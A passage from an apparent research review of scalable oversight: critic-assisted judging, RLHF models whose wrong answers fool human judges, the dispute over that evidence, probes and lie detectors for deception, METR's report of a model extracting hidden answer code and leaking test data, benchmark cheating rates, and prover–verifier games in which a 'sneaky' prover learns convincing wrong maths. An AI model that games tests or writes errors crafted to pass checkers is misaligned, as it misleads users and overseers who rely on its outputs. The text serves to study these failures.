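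Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead of overall accuracy, which can reward a judge who gives the same verdict every time. Macro-F1 averages a score for identifying correct answers with a score for identifying wrong ones. In the earlier example, the judge who believes everything has a macro-F1 of 0.47 and the judge who checks has 0.73, so the better judge now scores higher. Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 15.7 points for the Claude pair and 14 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the two pairings where the critic did not help, the judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken. They tended to summarize the critic's disagreement instead of verifying it.

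*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a test relevant to Roger's argument. The researchers told a Gemini model to give wrong final answers to mathematics problems, then rewarded it whenever a weaker model accepted its solution. Its early solutions contained unexplained leaps and remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, the model stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a model that had never received it. The researchers think that solving the problems was an easier way to earn the reward than defending wrong answers, as Roger's argument requires. However, this condition did not last when the judge was weakened and there was no critic. The model's accuracy rose and then fell as it learned to get wrong solutions accepted. The researchers call the instruction a relatively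 mild stress test, and a model that had acquired a deceptive goal through training might not abandon it so easily.

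## Wrong answers after training on human approval, and the dispute over the evidence

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch, even when nobody intends it to. They call this effect unintended sophistry, to distinguish it from deception that researchers deliberately prompt or train a model to produce. Their study took about 150 hours of human judging and compared a model's wrong answers before and after training. Critics later found serious problems in the training setup, although they did not repeat the human judging.

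### Three rewards and two groups of judges

Wen and colleagues started with two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. For QuALITY, they trained a Llama 2 model to imitate answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' debate study. For APPS, they trained a DeepSeek-Coder model to imitate the benchmark's reference programs. They then applied reinforcement learning, with two alternative rewards for QuALITY and one for APPS.

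The task-specific reward for QuALITY came from a model trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and their arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected. The general reward came from a model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, read two models' replies and pick the better one.

No large collection of human verdicts existed for the programs, so the researchers built a substitute. In a pilot study, judges mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model passed. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, not far below the correlation between judges (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

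The 35 QuALITY judges were native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The 10 APPS judges were students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. Both groups started out larger, but during a training phase the researchers dropped people who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. Judges had 3 minutes for each QuALITY answer and 10 for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output came from before or after the model's training.

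### The same questions before and after training

Training can change which questions a model gets wrong. If it removed all the mistakes that are easy to spot and left the hard ones, judges would accept a larger share of the remaining wrong answers, even if none of them had become more convincing. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the false acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This compares less optimized and more optimized wrong answers to the same questions.

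The control is even tighter on QuALITY than on programming tasks, because each question has only two candidate answers. A model that is wrong before and after training has argued for the same answer both times, so only its argument differs. Two faulty programs can be wrong in different ways, and the later one might be closer to correct. The method also leaves out questions that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, so it doesn't measure how convincing those new errors are.

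| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the judges' error rate ended above 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

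The two QuALITY runs began with the same model, but the false acceptance rate before training was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. The runs used different questions because the selection depended on what the trained model got wrong. Each rate is based on roughly 100 questions. If each output received one verdict, the margin of sampling error on each increase is about 13 points either way. All three increases are larger than that, but their size remains uncertain. The evidence is weakest for programming, where nine of the ten judges made more errors after training but the p-value was 0.049.

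The judges tried at least as hard after training as before. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY answers in both cases. They spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### How the wrong answers changed

Before training, the QuALITY model's output often undermined its own argument. In one case it supported one answer and then the other, and a judge noticed. After training, the output was more likely to support the same wrong answer throughout, and its faulty reasoning was harder to spot.

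The model invented evidence at both stages, but the later inventions looked more relevant. When asked about moving funds to open-access journals, it wrongly answered both times that publishers would end up with more money. Its first argument was general reasoning about publishers' budgets. Its second presented quotations with figures for the benefits to the British and Australian economies. The judge accepted the second answer and cited the statistics, although they did not concern publishers' funds. The judge had access to the passage, but checking quotations against several thousand words takes time.

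On APPS, wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a judge wrote. In the examples Wen and colleagues publish, wrong programs from the trained model passed all of the judge's tests, usually three to five. The model had never seen these tests, but it had learned to pass two easy ones, and the judges' tests were also easy.

The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more branching, so judges relied more on their tests. Some programs no longer contained the kind of line judges look for first. In one programming problem, a cinema clerk starts with no money and must give change to a queue of people holding 25-, 50- and 100-rouble notes. One line of the starting model's program looked back at the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and the judge rejected the program because of it. The trained model's program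 was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five of the judge's tests.

The trained model's more convincing wrong programs were not always closer to being correct than the earlier ones. The paper gives APPS scores for four pairs of wrong programs, and the trained model's program passed fewer of the benchmark's tests in two pairs and more in the other two. In one pair it passed 26.8% of the tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program, and the judge still accepted it. These pairs were chosen as examples, so they show that a program can get worse and more convincing at the same time, but not how often this happens.

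### A control trained on true correctness

Reinforcement learning might make a model's mistakes more convincing whatever the reward. To check this, Wen and colleagues trained models on the gold label, rewarding only correct QuALITY answers or programs that passed all the APPS tests. People then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false acceptance rate increased far less than it had under the three imperfect rewards.

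This is a good comparison for programs, because the reward covers everything the judge sees. On QuALITY, the control rewarded the choice of answer and ignored the argument. Its arguments were generally unconvincing, and judges often marked themselves as unsure, which counts as not accepting the answer. Part of the difference on QuALITY may therefore come from the control's untrained arguments. A fairer control would also reward accurate arguments.

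### A detector that worked on planted behaviour

Some researchers hope to catch misleading outputs by examining the model's internal activity instead of its text. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, from two examples. An assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and answers yes in one example and no in the other. They used the difference in activity between the two as a direction for scoring other outputs.

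They tested it on a sleeper agent, a model that a group including several of them had trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, was 99.3%. Guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and tried many settings. The improved probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but on their own trained model even the best settings did little better than guessing.

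The sleeper agent has a trigger that switches its behaviour, and a probe may succeed by detecting that switch. A model trained on approval has no such switch. It may write a wrong program the same way it writes a correct one, without representing the program as wrong, in which case there is no hidden deception for a probe to find. The result shows that a probe with a nearly perfect score on planted behaviour can be useless on wrong answers of another origin, but it doesn't prove that probes cannot detect deception that arises in training.

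*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) later found similar gaps when it tested lie detectors on deceptive responses from two Llama models. The detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance, when an added instruction had prompted the deception, but between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model had deceived without the instruction. Only 9% of the smaller model's deceptive test responses and 4% of the larger model's were spontaneous, so an average over all of them would have hidden the low scores on spontaneous deception.

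Instructed lies can also differ in kind from uninstructed ones. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of low-trust cases when it had only an incentive to lie and in 88% when it was instructed to. The figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro were 53% and 86%. The uninstructed lies relied less often on omission, coercion or invented policies. The instructed prompt also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone may not explain the difference. Even so, developing a detector on such prompts gives it fewer examples of the lies that models tell without instructions.

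### The missing stories

The dispute over Wen and colleagues' results began when other researchers tried to build on their code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that neither the trained model nor the reward model had enough information to tell right QuALITY answers from wrong ones. Their article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, appeared on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

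The reward models saw the question, the two candidate answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model in training did receive the story, but the code kept only the first few hundred of its roughly 5,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether each shortened story still contained enough to determine the answer, and found that 86–88% did not.

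For most questions, then, the model could only guess and make the guess sound good. When the critics reproduced the training, they also found that each resulting model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. If the original trained models behaved like this, many of their wrong answers resembled assigned ones, because the letter rather than the story determined the conclusion.

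The original paper's control complicates this account somewhat, because a model rewarded only for correct answers did become more accurate. If that model was also given shortened stories, it must still have had something to learn from, perhaps the wording of the options.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the QuALITY training with the general reward. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model write its reasoning before its answer. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions to tell it which quotations were genuine. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

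To find out how much of this came from the story, they restored the original restrictions and kept the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to guessing, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. What they call reward hacking, where the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. Elsewhere they attribute reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but this run suggests that the new model or prompts were enough to remove it.

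Their definition is also narrow. A model may still be learning to persuade if its reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance, and Wen and colleagues had reported that approval rose without a rise in correctness. The run therefore does not show whether a model without the story would again produce more convincing mistakes.

The objections to the programming experiment are milder. The experiment cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit encouraged dense programs that are hard for people to read, but they did not retrain a model without these limits. In an earlier version of their critique, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect on programs.

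### Whether the flaws were part of the design

In a statement that accompanied the earlier version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that flawed supervision was the point of the experiment. They said they had not prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They said they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate a rater who has no time to check a long text, much as debate experiments keep the story from the judge. They also said that truncation was common in popular training software, and that the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts but many others cannot.

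The comparison with debate is only partly convincing. The judges in those debates had verified quotations and usually an opponent to contradict the speaker, while the reward model had neither. A rater's haste explains why a reward might fail to penalize errors, but not why the model in training should lack the text it has to answer questions about.

Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions these restrictions. Its appendix does leave the story out of the reward models' listed inputs, but it also leaves the story out of the trained model's, although that model received part of it. Few readers could have worked out the setup from this. The main text describes the training as standard practice, whereas the reply calls it a model organism, meaning a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. Wen and colleagues accept that intention is a matter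 of degree and that people may reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

Both sides accept that optimizing for approval can reward a model for misleading people. Chandna and colleagues consider this clear in theory and say it has happened in commercial systems optimized on users' reactions. They doubt that the experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary training with paid raters, and think the experiment's setup inflated the effect.

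Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the training with the task-specific reward, so the human verdicts need to be considered separately. The judges had the whole story, regardless of what the models had seen, and accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers than of the starting model's. This comparison of two sets of errors still shows that a judge's false acceptance rate on a model's early mistakes can greatly underestimate the rate on mistakes the same model makes after optimization.

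The corrected run does not show whether better training removes the problem, because it measured accuracy and not how convincing the remaining errors were. If the false acceptance rate had also risen from 46.7% to 70.2% in that run, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would have fallen from 24% (51% × 46.7%) to 20% (28% × 70.2%). Users would see slightly fewer convincing mistakes overall, but a judge would be more likely to miss any given mistake. Finding out would require a new group of human judges to evaluate the corrected model's outputs.

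### Later evidence on ordinary training

Some later work supports the idea that responses can win more approval without being more truthful. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. On a benchmark about marketplaces, it also increased all four measured kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. On a second benchmark, about political neutrality, the increases ranged from about 4% to 10%. Because misleading language can accompany a correct answer, these results don't measure how many wrong answers a judge would accept.

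A reward that does not depend on truth can have a much larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained small Qwen models with a reward that depended only on how far they shifted a receiver's belief. In one test with stubborn receivers, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six within 100 training steps. This resembles Chandna and colleagues' account of what happened on QuALITY, where the reward model was given the argument but could not check it. It is weaker evidence about training in which raters can catch at least some falsehoods.

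In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) directly tested a weak reward for writing programs. Small models trained on 250 basic Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred per problem. Many programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Zhang audited all 2,821 such programs in the main experiment and found that about 48% were actually wrong. The rest had failed because of quirks in the tests or could not be confirmed as wrong.

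The share of these wrong programs did not grow over 400 training steps. The models had already been writing the same wrong programs before training, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones. On new problems, models trained on the weak tests did only 0.2 points worse. The share also did not grow in two other model families.

This counts against assuming that any leaky reward will make a model better at exploiting it. But Wen and colleagues used harder problems, from APPS, and models several times larger, and they trained on the two easiest tests available. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training. Zhang's experiment also had no human judges, so it cannot show whether the wrong programs became harder for people to catch.

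The research organization METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a large commercial model, in June, before its release. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

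| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the cheating attempts as successes would have made the model look more than twenty times as capable as counting them as failures. Discarding them leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR regards none of the three estimates as robust. Any cheating it missed counts as success in all three. Tests that rely on reviewers to find natural bugs have the same problem.

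Nobody told GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat, and OpenAI did not build it to demonstrate deception. In this respect it is better evidence about current practice than a 7-billion-parameter model trained on shortened stories. But METR did not test which part of the training caused the cheating, and it thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. The cheating also targeted automatic scoring, and METR recognized the attempts it reports, whereas Wen and colleagues were concerned with errors that people approve.

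Newer tests show large differences between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, from October 2026, reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 was the least likely to cheat, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75%, and Grok reached 78%. The Center's researchers first noticed such shortcuts in tests of freelance work, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. Such a fake is aimed at the person who looks at the finished product, so it is closer to the problem of human approval than a hacked test is.

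The security company Gray Swan tested models on 25 scenarios of its own. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, GPT-6.2 Astra sought a higher score without doing the task in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 11% on the other benchmark, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. The differences between models suggest that current training methods don't inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

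However, a low rate of observed misbehaviour can mean either that a model misbehaves less or that it is better at avoiding detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been visible too. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

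## A prover trained to write wrong solutions that pass the check

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write incorrect solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it when a smaller model rated the solutions convincing. Wen and colleagues' models also learned to get wrong answers accepted, although nobody had asked them for wrong answers.

They wanted to make correct solutions easier to check. A model trained only to reach the right answer solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. They hoped that a model would write more clearly if it also had to convince a weak checker. They used the wrong solutions to train the checker, which might otherwise have learned to accept anything that looked tidy. Researchers call this setup a prover–verifier game, after a 2021 proposal by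 Cem Anil and colleagues.

### Two roles for one prover

The prover, a large model from the GPT-4 family, plays two roles. In the helpful role, it is asked to solve the problem and explain each step. In the sneaky role, the prompt describes the task as a study aid and asks the model to introduce a subtle flaw, change the answer and not mention the flaw. The prover does not receive the correct answer, so it can also succeed in the sneaky role by making an unintentional mistake.

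The verifier is a much smaller model from the same family as the prover. In the main experiment, its pretraining used about a thousandth as much computation. Both models train on problems with known answers, but never on the same problems.

The verifier gives each solution z to a problem x a score V(x, z), which can be any number. It trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, a correct one z₊ and a wrong one z₋, and tries to minimize

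−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)) + λV(x, z)².

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the correct solution ranks higher. The last term applies to every solution and keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it, the verifier could add the same amount to all its scores for a problem and leave the loss unchanged. If the verifier gives the correct $8 solution to the pens question a score of 2 and the rounded $8.04 solution a score of 3, the loss without the last term is 1.31. If training swaps the two scores, the loss falls to 0.31.

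The prover's reward depends on whether the solution fits its role and on how the verifier's score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution fits if it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. If the score is above average, the reward is the difference between the score and the average when the solution fits, and minus that difference when it doesn't. If the score is below average, the reward is −1 in either case. The table applies this rule to four solutions to the pens question, with invented scores.

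| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.04 (wrong) | 3 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| $8 (correct) | 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| $10 (wrong) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $24 (wrong) | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

This reward prioritizes being convincing over fitting the role. The sneaky prover would lose 0.2 for a correct solution that scored only 0.2 above average, but 1 for an unconvincing wrong one. It can therefore learn to write convincing solutions before it learns to write wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a role-first reward, which gives −2 to any solution that doesn't fit the role and the verifier's score to the rest, but it worked less well.

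In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), training alternates between the prover and the verifier. The first wrong solutions the verifier sees are natural errors that the prover made before playing the game. The prover then trains against this verifier, usually until its wrong solutions in the sneaky role score as high as its correct ones in the helpful role. Some of its solutions go into the training data for the next verifier, which learns to reject the wrong ones, so the prover has to find a new weakness. Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the verifier's training data changes.

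### Why the soundness theorem does not cover these models

Kirchner and colleagues analyze an idealized version of the game in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring solutions from 0 to 1, and the prover then gives the best possible response in each role. They prove that the players are at equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing strategy, exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

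At equilibrium, the verifier is sound, meaning that every wrong solution scores 0. The verifier makes no mistakes on the solutions it receives, so the sneaky prover's wrong solution scores 0. If any other wrong solution to that question scored higher, the sneaky prover would have written that one instead.

A trained prover searches less thoroughly than the prover in the theorem, which can use any rule that assigns a solution to each question. A real network can represent only some of these rules, and it samples its words partly at random. Reinforcement learning may also settle on a fairly convincing wrong solution and miss a more convincing one. A wrong solution that would fool the verifier may therefore exist even if the trained prover fails to find it.

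The trained verifier also falls short of the one in the theorem, which has an average loss of exactly zero at equilibrium and so makes no mistakes. Any loss above zero can leave mistakes for a prover to exploit. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss, and it puts no limit on the verifier's ability. A verifier that already knew every answer would qualify, so the theorem doesn't show that a weak verifier would be enough.

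Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions and that training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. The theorem also requires that any solution that fits the role earn more than any solution that doesn't, and their reward breaks this condition by giving a flat −1 for below-average scores.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found a related problem in Anil and colleagues' original game, where the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Without certain restrictions on the players' strategies, the game's equilibria may not be valid proof systems, and it may also have valid proof systems that are not equilibria. Their own game uses the error on the worst question instead of the average error.

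Nobody can measure the worst case over all possible questions, so Hammond and Adam-Day approximated it in a test on computer programs. GPT-4o-mini planted small bugs in correct programs, with a median of seven single-character edits. A GPT-4o prover then discussed each program with a GPT-4o-mini verifier. They ran the test ten times for each program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most of the discussion formats they tried did significantly better on this measure than a verifier working alone. The count covers only the provers in the test.

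In their own protocol, Zhang and colleagues accept a model as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known limit, whatever strategy the prover uses. The verifiers in the prover–verifier game have no such limit.

### Attacks on the verifier

Without a guarantee, Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by attacking them. In normal training, one network plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, so learning to be helpful might make it less effective at being sneaky. They therefore trained separate attackers against the verifiers from five rounds of training, using three different rewards.

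Two attackers played only the sneaky role, one with the usual reward and the other with the role-first reward. Their attacks succeeded when 95% of their solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. The third attacker had no role, and its reward was the verifier's score whether its solutions were right or wrong. Its attack succeeded when fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, because training for high scores had by then eliminated most of the correct ones.

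The attackers generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by pretraining computation, no sneaky attack on a verifier from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to attackers with the usual reward and the score-only reward until round 4.

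These results measure how much effort an attacker needs, and an attacker who puts in more effort might still succeed. The criteria also depend on averages, so they can miss a serious weakness in the verifier that affects only some questions. If a sneaky prover found a type of wrong solution that always passes but can be used on only a tenth of the questions, its average score could stay low enough for the attack to count as a failure.

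A verifier that resists one attack may not resist another. In a separate experiment, Kirchner and colleagues ran the whole game with the score-only reward, without assigning provers a role. The verifiers generally became harder to fool using that reward. When the researchers then attacked them using the two sneaky rewards, the verifiers' resistance had improved in some cases but not in others.

A larger verifier is not always better. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the sneaky attacks did not become harder over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. A verifier only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions. They could not rule out that different training settings would have fixed both problems.

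### From nonsense about lemonade to one bad division

The wrong solutions with high scores show what kinds of weakness the sneaky prover found. One problem asks how many glasses of lemonade Alex has left after he makes 120 and sells 60% of them. He sells 72, so 48 are left.

Early in round 1, the sneaky prover writes four paragraphs of free association and a closing sentence. The text includes a search for a clue in the meaning of the word "lemonade", speculation that Alex's relatives may have put pressure on him, a claim that women who sell lemonade often have large families, and a statement that the solution is wrong. It ends with the conclusion that the 120 glasses "would only be 40%". That is the correct percentage of unsold glasses, but the solution never calculates the number of unsold glasses.

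A reader can reject this solution without doing any arithmetic, but the verifier gave it a high score. The rounds are numbered from 0, so this verifier had already trained on sneaky solutions from the previous round, but it had evidently not learned to reject this kind of nonsense. The solution exploits a weakness in a small model that a human judge is unlikely to share.

By late round 3, the prover can produce something much closer to a real solution. In one problem, Tom and Jerry want to paint a living room of 600 square feet and bedrooms of 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet, and they split the cost equally. The table compares the correct solution with the sneaky one.

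| Step | Correct solution | Sneaky solution |
|---|---|---|
| Total area | 600 + 300 + 250 = 1,150 square feet | The same |
| Paint needed | 1,150 ÷ 400 = 2.875 gallons | 1,150 ÷ 400 = 3.25 gallons |
| Paint to buy | 3 gallons | 4 gallons |
| Total cost | $150 | $200 |
| Each person's share | $75 | $100 |

Only the division is wrong, and every later step follows from it. The solution correctly explains that the result must be rounded up to a whole gallon because nobody can buy part of one. This explanation justifies rounding 3.25 up to 4, and may distract the reader from checking the 3.25 itself. A judge without a calculator could still catch the error by noticing that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet, which is enough.

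The paint solution looks just like the planted error in the pens example, but no person chose to corrupt the division. The prover generated many wrong solutions, and training reinforced those that the verifier scored highly.

Another high-scoring solution from late round 3 is less subtle. The problem asks how many trees a man needs if he burns five logs a day from November 1 through February 28 and gets 75 logs from each tree. In the solution, November has 11 days, 28 minus 11 is 14, 70 divided by 75 is 16.67, and the man needs 17 trees. The correct answer is 8 trees, because he burns 600 logs over 120 days.

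Kirchner and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. In later rounds, the lowest-rated portion of each solution still scored very low on average, but the average rating across all portions rose. So the solutions still had flaws that GPT-4 could find, but the rest of the reasoning was sounder.

The type of flaw can also change between rounds. OpenAI prints two sneaky answers to a question about the age of Shawna's father. Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The round 1 answer correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. The round 3 answer multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its multiplications are all correct, so a judge has to check the answer against the question to find the error.

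### Learning to recognize the writer

A verifier can learn to reject sneaky solutions without learning to check mathematics. Most of the helpful prover's solutions are correct and most of the sneaky prover's are wrong, so a verifier can do well in training by identifying which role produced a solution. For example, if the sneaky prover always writes longer introductions, a long introduction reliably predicts a wrong answer.

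Every 400 training steps, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small discriminator to guess which of the two roles had written a solution. By the end of the first round, its AUROC had risen close to 1, meaning it could tell the roles apart almost perfectly. In the last round, the AUROC stayed near 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

Such a small model probably relied on surface features, since it could hardly have checked the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that once the roles are this easy to tell apart, further examples do not make the verifier more robust. With the role-first reward, the roles remained easy to separate throughout training. That reward quickly pushed the sneaky prover towards wrong answers, and the researchers think the sneaky and helpful provers settled into distinct styles. This may explain why attacks on the verifier did not become steadily harder from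 round to round.

The near-chance result in the last round is encouraging but has two possible explanations. The sneaky prover may have learned to write wrong solutions in the helpful prover's style. It may also have written many correct solutions, because verifiers from late rounds were hard to fool and the usual reward lets the prover put off writing wrong solutions. Correct solutions from both roles would look alike. Comparing only the wrong solutions from each role would distinguish between these explanations. A larger discriminator might also find differences in style that a very small one misses.

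Kirchner and colleagues avoid the problem in another test by using only solutions from the helpful prover, so the verifier can't rely on differences between the two roles. They sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem, built sets with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones, and selected the solution the verifier scored highest in each set. The selected solution was correct more often in later rounds. But the prover also changed from round to round, so the improvement may come partly from clearer solutions.

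### What people were asked to judge

According to the paper's abstract, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's as training progressed. These findings come from two studies of very different quality.

In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. They made 15,983 judgments. The researchers assigned solutions at random and gave each contractor a balanced mix of correct and wrong ones from each stage of training. No contractor worked for more than four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. Contractors did not learn whether their judgments were right. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

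The solutions in this study came from the starting model, the model trained only for correctness, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. None came from the sneaky prover, so every wrong solution was a failed attempt to solve the problem.

People judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but according to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

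This is good evidence that training a prover against a verifier can keep its solutions legible to people, but weaker evidence about the detection rate. Half the solutions were correct, so making those clearer could raise overall accuracy even if people caught no more of the wrong ones.

The questions may also have changed between rounds. The researchers needed both a correct and a wrong solution to each problem, so in each round they left out about a third of the problems, for which the prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all wrong. As the prover improves, the problems it still misses may become harder or easier to judge. Wen and colleagues avoided this by comparing wrong answers to the same questions before and after training.

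The helpful prover's mistakes are natural errors, but the game may still have shaped them, because the same network had also learned to play the sneaky role. The helpful prover also received a smaller penalty for a mistake that scored slightly above average than for one that scored below average, which received a flat −1. A very convincing mistake could receive a penalty larger than that, so the overall effect is unclear.

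People judged the sneaky solutions only in an earlier pilot with 10 contractors, who had a minute for each solution. Over a month, they worked through the solutions in the order of the training rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot potentially flawed because they suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results.

In the pilot, people labelled a comparatively high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but the share fell over the rounds. Tired judges do worse on whatever comes last, so fatigue would exaggerate this decline and could even produce it when the solutions were no harder. Practice would normally hide some of a real decline, because judges would be at their best when they reached the hardest solutions. Suppose measured accuracy fell from 85% to 75%. Harder solutions would account for a 20-point drop if practice had raised final-round accuracy by 10 points, but for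 no drop if fatigue had lowered it by 10 points.

Practice might also have made the judges less accurate. A judge who spent the first week on solutions like the lemonade one could have learned to look for rambling, and then trusted fluent solutions too readily. Mixing the rounds in random order, as the main study did, would have kept all of these effects from coinciding with the stage of training.

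OpenAI's short account says that the sneaky solutions initially confuse human evaluators, but it doesn't mention the pilot's problems. The paper relies on the pilot when it describes as surprising that wrong solutions that are harder for small verifiers seem harder for people too. Because the two studies used different time limits and groups of judges, comparing them can't show whether people miss more sneaky solutions than natural errors.

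The paper has a large and fairly careful human study of natural errors, although it reports accuracy rather than a detection rate. It has strong evidence that optimized wrong answers fooled small verifiers, but only a flawed pilot testing them on people. Kirchner and colleagues did not test people on errors planted by hand or with advisers assigned a wrong answer, although showing a judge one solution and no reply resembles consultancy. They also suggest that the sneaky prover could replace the tampering that supplied CriticGPT's training data.

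### A sneaky translator that knows the answer

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee put the original accuracies at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. They try to remove the gap by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution.

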